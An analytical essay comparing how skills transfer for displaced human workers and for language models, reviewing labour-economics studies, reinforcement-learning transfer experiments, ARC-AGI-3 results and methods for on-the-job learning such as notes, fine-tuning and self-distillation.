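How much workers lost depended heavily on the direction of the move. Gathmann and Schönberg's measure of distance is the same in both directions, so a salesperson who becomes a clerk keeps 92% of their task-specific skill, as does a clerk who becomes a salesperson. Neffke and colleagues estimated, in years of schooling, how much a worker would have to learn for the new job and how much of their existing skill would go unused. By this measure, going from sales to clerical work was the most common move into more demanding work, and the reverse was the most common move into less demanding work. Workers who moved up lost 8.9% on average and caught up with their twins within about seven years, while those who moved down lost 22.4% and were still behind after fifteen.

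So the people with the most to learn did better than those with the least, probably because they learned the skills they lacked. Some went back to school, and the share with a degree rose from 6.2% to 9% in the three years after displacement. The gap barely narrowed when the researchers reweighted the groups to have similar characteristics before displacement, which suggests it didn't arise mainly because abler workers were more likely to move up.

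This makes wage losses harder to use as evidence about transfer. A banker who takes a job on a building site earns less partly because nobody there needs banking skills, even if the banker still has them. Transfer is about whether experience in banking makes someone better at building.

Pay can also fall when a worker's skills and occupation stay the same. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025), in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change*, found that manufacturers have historically paid substantial wage premiums, and that displaced manufacturing workers lose more in premiums than displaced service workers do. This might explain part of the 8.7% loss among people who stayed in their occupation. Wage losses after displacement therefore probably overstate how much usable skill people have lost.

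### Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI

Recent research on whether workers in AI-exposed occupations can change jobs is moderately encouraging. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates workers in 300 occupations on characteristics that would help them through a job change. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million have above-median "adaptive capacity". This rating is an estimate of how well they could cope with losing a job, not a record of actual job changes.

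Government-funded retraining provides more direct evidence. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examines 1.9 million periods of training in the United States between 2012 and 2024 and compares the trainees with similar job seekers who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

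People can evidently benefit from training for different work, but part of the increase may have come because employers were short of staff. In an earlier version of the paper, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) found that the positive returns came mostly from the years when labour markets were tightest. They suggested that employers may then give more weight to a completed course as a signal, which would raise trainees' pay even if they had learned no more than earlier trainees.

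### How long a new hire takes to become productive

Wages say little about how quickly people learn a job, so Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, asked managers. At 2,747 Danish firms, they asked about a new hire aged 35 or older in the firm's most common occupation. How many years would this person need at the firm before more time there brought no substantial gain in productivity? The average answers depended on the job and on the person's relevant experience elsewhere:

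| Relevant experience elsewhere | All jobs | Jobs that take a novice one year | Jobs that take a novice five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the jobs that took longest to learn, each of the first few years of relevant experience cut the learning time at the firm by almost a year. That is strong transfer, though between similar jobs. People with a decade or more of relevant experience still took about eight months on average to stop improving much, presumably because they had to learn the firm's own systems, customers and habits. Patel's figure of six months or more is close to this Danish one, but it measures when new staff cover their cost.

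New hires are useful long before they reach full productivity. Caplin and colleagues estimated that productivity grows by 7.6% a year in the slowest jobs, where reaching full productivity takes 5.9 years. This implies that a novice in those jobs starts at about 64% of full productivity. In jobs where it takes one year, a novice starts at about 89%. Both figures depend on a model in which pay and productivity balance out over the whole period of employment, and the true starting levels could be lower.

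The same study found that productivity rises with time at a firm two to three times as fast as wages do. In the jobs that take longest to learn, firms would typically pay the full rate from the first day to someone with five to nine years of relevant experience, even though that person still had 1.6 years of learning ahead. Studies based on pay, such as Kambourov and Manovskii's, may therefore miss much of the skill people acquire at a particular firm. That gives some support to Patel's view that knowledge of one workplace matters, even though employers seem to pay little extra for it.

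### A fair comparison with models

Testing whether models generalise worse than people requires comparing how well each carries skill between similarly different fields. A model that practises legal work and gains little in chemistry has not obviously done worse than a lawyer would. It should be compared with a lawyer on their first day in a laboratory, but it is usually compared with a trained chemist.

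Even that comparison is unfair, because a model's pretraining data includes text about chemistry. The model might do better than the lawyer on the first day even if its legal training didn't help. To isolate transfer, researchers have to compare the model's chemistry scores before and after the legal training.

Humans have a clearer advantage in learning after the first day. The average novice in the Danish survey needed 2.2 years to become fully productive. That is slow, but the novices learned during ordinary work, without anyone building a simulator or scoring thousands of attempts at the same task. Researchers use the term "sample efficiency" for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. To compare a model's sample efficiency fairly with a new employee's, a firm would have to give both the same documents, feedback and access to colleagues, and measure their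 performance after a day, a month and a year. Failing to improve over that year would count against the model far more than a poor first day.

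## Experiments that train a model on one kind of work and test it on another

Transfer is easier to measure in models than in people. Economists cannot observe how the same person would have done in a different career, so they compare people who are statistically similar. With models, researchers can train a copy on one kind of work and compare it with the original on other kinds. The two differ only in that training, so any difference between their scores comes from the training or from chance variation in the tests.

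For each kind of work, the gain is the model's score after training minus its score before. The held-out gain is the average gain across all the kinds of work the model did not train on. If skill transfers easily, the held-out gain should be a large fraction of the gain on the work the model did train on (the held-in gain).

### Training in one environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with five text-based environments, each with its own commands. In WebShop, a model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items as in the video game Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores such as heating or slicing food, and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid and picks things up.

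The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. Each run used a single environment and GRPO, with eight attempts per task. They then tested the model on new tasks from all five environments. These are the gains for the 7-billion-weight model, in percentage points:

| Trained in | Held-in gain | Average held-out gain | Best held-out result | Worst held-out result |
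|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 | BabyAI, +12.21 | ALFWorld, −2.43 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 | WebShop, +18.48 | ALFWorld, −9.81 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 | BabyAI, +10.95 | SearchQA, +1.00 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 | BabyAI, +5.91 | SearchQA, −1.60 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 | TextCraft, +5.62 | WebShop, −18.34 |

The averages are

held-in: (57.91 + 14.93 + 47.25 + 65.44 + 21.79) / 5 = 41.46

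held-out: (4.75 + 5.91 + 6.65 + 3.13 − 3.23) / 5 = 3.44.

The model therefore gained about 12 points in its training environment for every point it gained elsewhere. The smaller model's average held-out gain was similar, at 3.3 points.

Of the 20 held-out changes, 15 were positive. The largest was in WebShop, where the score rose from 28.59 to 47.07 after the model trained in SearchQA. This gain came from better searching. Before training, the model tended to paste a shopper's whole request into WebShop's search box, which returned many irrelevant products. After training, it searched for the key details. The two environments look different, but both reward good searching. Yet training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

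The largest loss came from training in BabyAI, which cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model coming to depend on that list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the loss. Individual results like these are probably less reliable than the averages.

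Transfer was much stronger within an environment. When the 7-billion-weight model trained on only the easier half of WebShop's tasks, its score on the harder half rose from 17.4 to 77.5. So the model had learned more than the answers to particular tasks, but most of what it learned was useful only in the environment where it trained. Some of this was presumably local rules, such as which commands ALFWorld accepts. Those rules are no use elsewhere, so the 12-to-1 ratio may understate how well the more general skills carried over.

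### Training in several environments

If Amodei is right that varied practice makes a model general, gains in environments a model wasn't trained in should grow as researchers add training environments. Xi and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their results allow a rough check. They took 7-billion-weight models that had each been trained in one of five environments and trained them in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Testing each model in the three remaining environments gives 60 held-out scores. These averaged about 3.8 points above the original model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment.

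On average, then, training in a second environment added almost nothing to performance on the rest, but the results varied widely. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the other three scores by an average of 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 5. Frontier labs use far more than two environments, so this is only weak evidence against Amodei's view.

The same runs give more encouraging evidence on whether one model can hold several skills. Training in a second environment lowered the model's score in the first by an average of only 2 points. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. But the earlier training did not raise the model's final score in the new environment, which averaged about 2 points below that of a model trained only in that environment.

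Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, and the two methods worked about equally well. This left no environment on which to test transfer, but the results suggest that a lab could build a broad model by adding one domain at a time, even if training in each new domain did little to improve performance in the others.

### Mathematics, code and less structured subjects

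The five environments are mostly games and simple simulations. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked at subjects closer to professional work, using 16 benchmarks that covered mathematics, code, and a third group of tasks in law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables. They expected different results on the third group because its problems call for interpretation and outside knowledge, whereas mathematics and code follow precise rules.

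In an initial comparison of 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. These averages are shaky, partly because eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains. Some scores also changed much more than the average. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else, while the 14-billion-weight version gained about 25 on code and 24 on everything else.

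Changes that large may partly reflect whether a model puts its answer in a form the grader can read. One of the original models scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers per question, where guessing would score about 33%. A score that far below chance probably has a cause other than weak medical knowledge.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which is better evidence. They took three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects that require reasoning, using 40,000 problems for each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two domains combined. It improved at code, but a decline in the other subjects outweighed that gain. Training on code also lowered scores in the other subjects, and it improved mathematics less than training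 on mathematics improved code.

The copy trained on the other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the law, finance and medical tests, even though these were the closest to its own domain. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects have little in common, so practice in one may not help with the next. In the comparison of existing models, one trained on finance fell from 64.2% to 48.4% at checking statements against tables.

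We would expect transfer between mathematics and code if models learn to reason through a sequence of exact steps. This transfer would help explain why models have become so strong in both, but it wouldn't imply much about accountancy. The lack of transfer to medicine or law may simply be because questions in those subjects often require facts that practice in algebra doesn't teach. A frontier model has already learned far more medicine and law than a model with 1.5 billion weights, so better reasoning might help it more.

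### Which features of an environment help

A lab that cannot build a training environment for every kind of work would want to know which environments most improve a model's performance on the other kinds. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They used four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid called Sokoban, and a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so in their main comparison they had it imitate worked examples from every environment except Sokoban before starting reinforcement learning.

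Training in one environment raised the model's score in that environment by an average of 36 points, but all 12 held-out scores fell, by an average of 4.4 points. The "tax" in the paper's title refers to this loss, and choosing a training environment is largely a matter of limiting it. Training on SciWorld lowered held-out scores the least, by an average of 2.2 points, followed by Sokoban at 3.7, WebShop at 4.7 and ALFWorld at 6.7.

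Liu and colleagues link these differences to how much information the model has to read at each step and how much planning a task requires. They measured the information in characters of text and estimated the planning from the number of steps the model took, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per step | Average steps | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
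| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Training did the least harm in the two environments that give the model a lot to read and require long plans. WebShop also has a lot to read but requires less planning, and ALFWorld has much less to read. Realism doesn't explain the order, because ALFWorld simulates household chores, yet training on it did more harm than training on an abstract puzzle about boxes.

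Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers changed one of the features directly. In about half of the model's practice attempts, they added irrelevant details to what it read, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the tasks or their solutions. In the main comparison, this raised the combined held-out success rate by 7% after training in ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban. These are relative changes, and most scores remained below where they had started. The added details probably helped because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered, a skill useful in other environments, instead of relying on the fixed wording of one.

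Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues trained the model in Sokoban without letting it write out its reasoning, its gain in Sokoban rose from 35.7 to 60.7 points, but its scores in the three environments it wasn't trained in were all lower. Its ALFWorld score, for example, fell from 20.0% to 9.2%. After training in ALFWorld without written reasoning, it succeeded at only 1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% when it could reason. A model that acts without reasoning first can apparently do well by memorising what works in one environment. Frontier models normally reason before they act, so they may be less prone to this.

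The broad coverage of the early imitation stage also helped the model keep the skills it included, but made those it left out easier to lose. After training in Sokoban, the model's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% if it had seen no WebShop examples, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% if it had. The examples did not include Sokoban. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score held steady in the model that had seen no examples but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the one that had.

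### Simulated companies and larger models

The most favourable evidence for transfer comes from environments that resemble office work. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and policies. The model plays a customer support agent with 23 software tools. One task might be to check whether the parts in an order are compatible, suggest a replacement and work out the new price. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model applied it. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training environments, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the skills transfer.

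They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 of these tasks, going through them once. On 150 other tasks from the same company, its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, a gain of 11.39 points. It also improved on four outside tests:

| Outside test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel, making several software calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
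| BFCL Simple, making a single call | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |

The retail test is close to the training work, but Toolathlon is less so. Its 108 tasks include managing computer clusters and marking students' assignments. After training, the model solved 19 of them in all three runs, up from 10 before, so it also became more reliable. Mehta and colleagues break down the Toolathlon score by type of task only for the trained model, so it is hard to tell which types improved.

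Some of the gain may have come from general working habits. In CoreCraft, a search returns at most ten results, and models often treat the first ten as a complete list. An agent that learns to check for more would do better in almost any office software. GLM 4.6 became more thorough after training, averaging 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task instead of 27.9. Carrying over such habits would still be valuable transfer, but it is different from using knowledge of customer service to manage a computer cluster.

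Training in a single simulated company still covers a narrow range of work. In *AGENTMERCURY*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) automatically generated 4,783 simulated companies across 14 industries and 50 countries. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 3,200 tasks from this collection. Its average score on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a separate benchmark of business software tasks, rose from 12.3 to 15.7. Scores improved in seven of the eight areas but fell from 9.2 to 5.6 in customer service.

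More surprisingly, the model's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, rose from 45.9 to 56.0. It also gained 7.4 points on a programming benchmark and 9.9 on customer service for an airline, but did not improve on the same work for a telecoms company. A larger model with 35 billion weights gained less in mathematics, where it already scored 91%, but its score for making software calls rose from 31.1 to 42.5.

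Taken at face value, this is the best evidence of distant transfer in any of these experiments. But practice on business tasks helped three times as much with contest mathematics as with other business tasks, which is odd. The model may have learned to finish its answers. Jeong and Yoon report that far fewer of its responses ran into the length limit as training went on, and that alone would improve its results on long mathematics problems without making it better at mathematics. Their main comparison is also with the untrained model. Showing that the variety of companies helped would require a comparison with a model trained on equally many tasks from a single company.

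Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon provide a check on whether training in tool use improves everything. In *Rufus-Air*, they trained a model with 106 billion weights in eight successive stages and measured the effect of each. One stage consisted of about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments, such as creating a playlist in an invented music service. It raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, by 7.8 points, and the score on a retail customer service test by 9.8.

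Scores on mathematics, programming, science and following instructions rose by only 0.5 to 3.0 points in that stage. Even these gains may be partly noise, since the starting model scored 71.1% on the science test in one evaluation and 73.4% in another. Chang and colleagues conclude that their method "moves most where it spends the most training signal". The retail gain may not be wholly new skill either, because an earlier stage had included a public dataset named after the same family of tests. (Their search for copied test questions found none.)

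In a later stage, which is a cleaner example of transfer between tools, Chang and colleagues trained the model to do research with one search engine and tested it with another. Its scores on three research benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 5.4 points. Practice with one tool can evidently help with another, even though, as ChinaTalk points out, practice in a copy of PowerPoint is often specific to PowerPoint.

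### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Weights | Training | Gain on the same or similar work | Gain on other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 7 billion | One of five text environments | +41.5 | +3.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | One of four text environments | +36.3 | −4.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Mathematics problems | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 357 billion | One simulated company | +11.4 | +2.0 to +7.4 |
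| Jeong and Yoon | 4 billion | Thousands of simulated companies | +3.4 | −0.6 to +10.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | 106 billion | Synthetic tool-use tasks | +7.8 and +9.8 | +0.5 to +3.0 |

Training on CoreCraft raised scores on outside tests by an average of 5.2 points, or 45% of the gain on CoreCraft itself. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, the outside gain was 3.4 points, or 8% of the gain on the training tasks. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two results, which is mainly in the gains on the training tasks. A small model that has never seen ALFWorld can improve enormously by learning how it works, whereas GLM 4.6 could already handle much of what a support agent does. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but neither result suggests that training in one environment greatly improves a model's general abilities.

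Model size might explain the remaining difference. A larger model has more knowledge and a wider range of habits for training to draw out, and the two largest models improved on every outside test reported for them. Comparisons within the studies give this explanation less support. Xi and colleagues got almost the same held-out gain from both of their models. Hu and colleagues found that, in larger versions of the same models, gains grew more in the trained domain than elsewhere. But none of the models in those comparisons had more than 32 billion weights, so size might start to matter beyond that.

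Mehta and colleagues favour realism as the explanation, but they have no direct evidence for it because they did not train a second model in a less realistic version of CoreCraft. Their explanation also conflicts with Sokoban's good results at Meta. The two findings may still be compatible, because a realistic company has incomplete records, irrelevant information and tasks that take many steps, which are roughly the features that Liu and colleagues found helpful. If those features explain the results, a lab could also add them to an unrealistic environment, probably at lower cost.

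The results most consistently support the view that training helps more when the test resembles it. Training on search helped with shopping, training on mathematics helped with code, and training on tool use helped mainly with other tool use. CoreCraft and its outside tests all have the model call software tools, while each environment used by Xi and colleagues has its own set of commands. Much office work also goes through software that an agent can call as a tool, so practice in simulated companies would probably carry over to a fair range of digital office tasks. The results are weaker evidence that it would help with other kinds of work.

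### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used small open models and a single environment or subject, while frontier labs train much larger models on many kinds of tasks at once. Foody's figure of 50,000 tasks a month for certain customers is 50 times the number Mehta and colleagues used in total. These differences could change the result, because a model trained in a single environment can succeed with a shortcut that works only there, such as relying on BabyAI's list of actions. Across thousands of environments, such shortcuts fail more often, so training should favour habits that work in most of them.

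This is a reason to expect more transfer at the frontier, but none of these experiments establishes it. The two-environment runs found almost no benefit from variety, and the AgentMercury results, which come closest to training at that breadth, have other possible explanations. All the held-out tests also use tasks that software or another model can score, so they provide little evidence about work that isn't grindable in Patel's sense.

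## Whether models can learn an unfamiliar job in use

A model whose skills transfer poorly could still spread through the economy if it learned each workplace the way a new hire does. The best-known test of a similar ability is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. Frontier models scored below 1% on it at its launch in March 2026, and one came close to 100% in September. But a game is much simpler than a job, and a model that works out a game loses what it learned unless something saves it.

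### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished it.

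The scoring rewards players who need little experience. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the model needed. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the model can think for as long as it likes. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game they count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a model that matches people on four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%.

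The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Part of the difficulty was probably reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were approximate, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape.

Memory was another problem. The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model also wrote about a sixth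 as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark and any customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now reports one score from its standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and another from a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long sessions.

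| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the harness, but this is presumably the adapter score. The same list shows that the ability is still confined to the strongest models, as Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%.

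With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this by working out the rules and writing them down in a compact notation of its own. Running the model cost roughly $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they practised.

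They would be less impressive if the labs had trained their models on similar games. The foundation thinks something like this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that numbering. The foundation keeps most ARC-AGI-3 games private and makes them unlike the public ones, but a lab could still generate thousands of similar games.

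There is some evidence of this for an earlier model, Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre. A similar private test of the models that now score near 100% would show how far their ability extends beyond this style of game.

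### What the games leave out

Every game is grindable in Patel's sense and takes a person about 20 minutes at most. A player can learn everything that matters by trying things, but an employee who does the same may pay the wrong supplier and might not learn of the mistake until an auditor calls months later. Other workplace rules are unwritten, and only colleagues know them.

The benchmark also doesn't require a model to remember anything from one game to the next, whereas most of a new hire's improvement comes from carrying Monday's lessons into Tuesday. This may be one reason why high scores on it don't guarantee competence at work. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

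### Long sessions and their memory cost

The simplest way to let a model learn on the job is never to end the session. The Danish managers' estimates suggest that even an experienced hire keeps improving substantially for about eight months. If a session could hold all that experience, the model's weights would not need to change.

The obstacle is memory. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token and consults them when it predicts later ones. This store, the key-value cache, is what lets it use a fact it has seen only once. Patel works out its size for Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, with each token. By comparison, the model's 70 billion weights of 16 bits each had to absorb 15 trillion tokens of training text:

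(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The session therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token as training does. A session of a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes the weights occupy. If an employee took in a million tokens a week (an invented figure), six months at one firm would require more than 8 terabytes, and the next firm would need its own cache.

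Newer designs reduce this load by consulting only part of the cache or compressing it, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. His deeper objection is that people learn a job by forgetting most of the detail and keeping some general lessons, which they can apply to cases they haven't seen. He thinks a cache that preserves everything skips the step that produces those lessons. Astra's play suggests that this is too strong, since the model turned what it saw into general rules within a session, but it doesn't show whether the model could do the same with six months of emails.

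### Written notes and searchable history

Notes take up much less storage. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the earlier stretches for anything the notes missed. OpenAI added this experimental feature because repeated summaries lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed.

ARC-AGI-3 results give a rough idea of how much information a model can lose when it relies on notes. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra kept its notes but not its earlier reasoning, and scored at most 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, and each run cost less than the cheapest run in the standard harness. The model evidently worked out useful things that it didn't write down, or didn't write down well enough, and had to work them out again.

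Patel doubts that notes can build skill. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try it once and then leave written advice for the next student, who has never played either. The comparison suits skills that depend on practice, such as an editor's feel for a good clip, but it fits less well with much of what a new employee has to learn. One sentence can fully convey which customers pay late or who signs off on refunds.

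Experiments with agents' notes support this distinction. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents write "skills", reusable instructions drawn from their own experience, and tested them on 20 tasks. Every method of writing skills beat having none. The skills helped with tasks that follow a clear, repeatable procedure, but agents struggled to learn anything useful for open-ended tasks. Stronger models did not reliably write better skills, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

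A single test score can't show whether an agent is learning, because a capable agent may do well from the start. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) therefore compares agents' scores on 100 related tasks when they work through them in order, getting feedback and keeping their notes, with their scores when they do each task independently. The difference measures what they gained from experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also tests agents on sequences of tasks, but uses more realistic office work, with 19 simulated applications and almost 24,000 real files. The agents' weights stay fixed, but they carry notes and other saved material from task to task. The paper concludes that continual learning is still a key challenge for today's agents.

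### Tuning a model on one company's data

A firm can also put its knowledge into a model's weights by training the model further on the firm's documents or code. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model tuned on one company's internal code. The model excelled at changing the company's existing software but got worse at general reasoning and standard programming tasks.

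Training a model on a new job can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a model stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Training on a firm's code changes those weights to predict that code better, and nothing in the new data penalises a change that damages, say, the model's French. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on worked examples cut scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. In one case, the tuned model solved an algebra problem correctly but wrote its answer with a capital R, although it was told to use lower case. This sort of failure would frustrate an office, because the model has learned the specialist part of the job but can no longer be trusted to follow a simple request.

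Forgetting is partly avoidable. The company in the software study reduced it by mixing some of the model's original training data into the new data, and by starting from a checkpoint saved before the original training had finished. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that replaying old data helps greatly, although a model with limited capacity will still forget something. But the labs don't share their pretraining data, so most firms have little to replay.

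Gentler training is an alternative that needs no old data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compares settings that produced similar gains on the new task and finds that low learning rates caused little forgetting, while high ones could cause a lot. The last small gains on the new task often came with the most forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the rate during training according to how badly the model predicts the current data. It reduced forgetting by 93% on average, with accuracy on the new task close to that of ordinary tuning. So a 33-point loss reflects careless tuning more than an unavoidable effect of tuning. Some methods still involve a trade-off. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which covers a model tuned on Panasonic's technical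 reports, notes that updating only a small set of added weights tends to preserve more of a model's other abilities but usually teaches it less.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model tuned on one real company's data does better at another company. So it is unclear how much such a model learns general skills, such as working in a large, untidy codebase, and how much it learns one firm's habits. The closest substitute is training in CoreCraft, a simulated retailer, which improved results on outside tests, but none of those tests used a real second firm. If the gains don't carry over to other firms, tuning could still be worthwhile for a bank with thousands of programmers, but a dentist's office would be unlikely to pay for it. Any firm would also have to repeat the tuning when it moved to a newer model.

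### On-policy self-distillation

The method that Patel considers most promising is meant to move what a model learned in a session into its weights. When NVIDIA combined its specialists, one model wrote an answer and another graded every token. Here the same model does both, writing as the "student" and grading as the "teacher", and only the teacher has the whole session in view. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work because a model that sees a worked solution or an error message can often judge an answer better than it could write one without help.

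Suppose that a model has spent a week in a firm's accounts department. Training would then go as follows:

1. The student receives a task from that department, without any record of the week, and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads the student's attempt with the record of the week in view. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The training software compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same point.
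4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, which it treats as fixed during the update.
5. It repeats this with new attempts and tasks, until the student behaves much as if it could see the record.

*iSDFT* (2026) gives the mathematics. If *P* is the student's probability for a token and *T* is the teacher's, the gap at each point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

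gap = Σ P × ln(P / T),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Imagine that Maria approves large invoices at this firm, and the student has reached the word that names the approver. It gives "Maria" a probability of 20% and "Finance" 80%, while the teacher, which has seen Maria approve several, gives them 90% and 10%. The gap is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. Once training has raised the student's probability for "Maria" to 80%, the gap is only 0.04.

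This avoids two weaknesses of RLVR. It needs no automatic check of the work, so it could in principle be used for tasks that are hard to score. The student also gets a correction at every token instead of one grade for a whole attempt. It also makes more sense than training a model to reproduce a transcript of its week's work, since an accountant doesn't improve by memorising every email.

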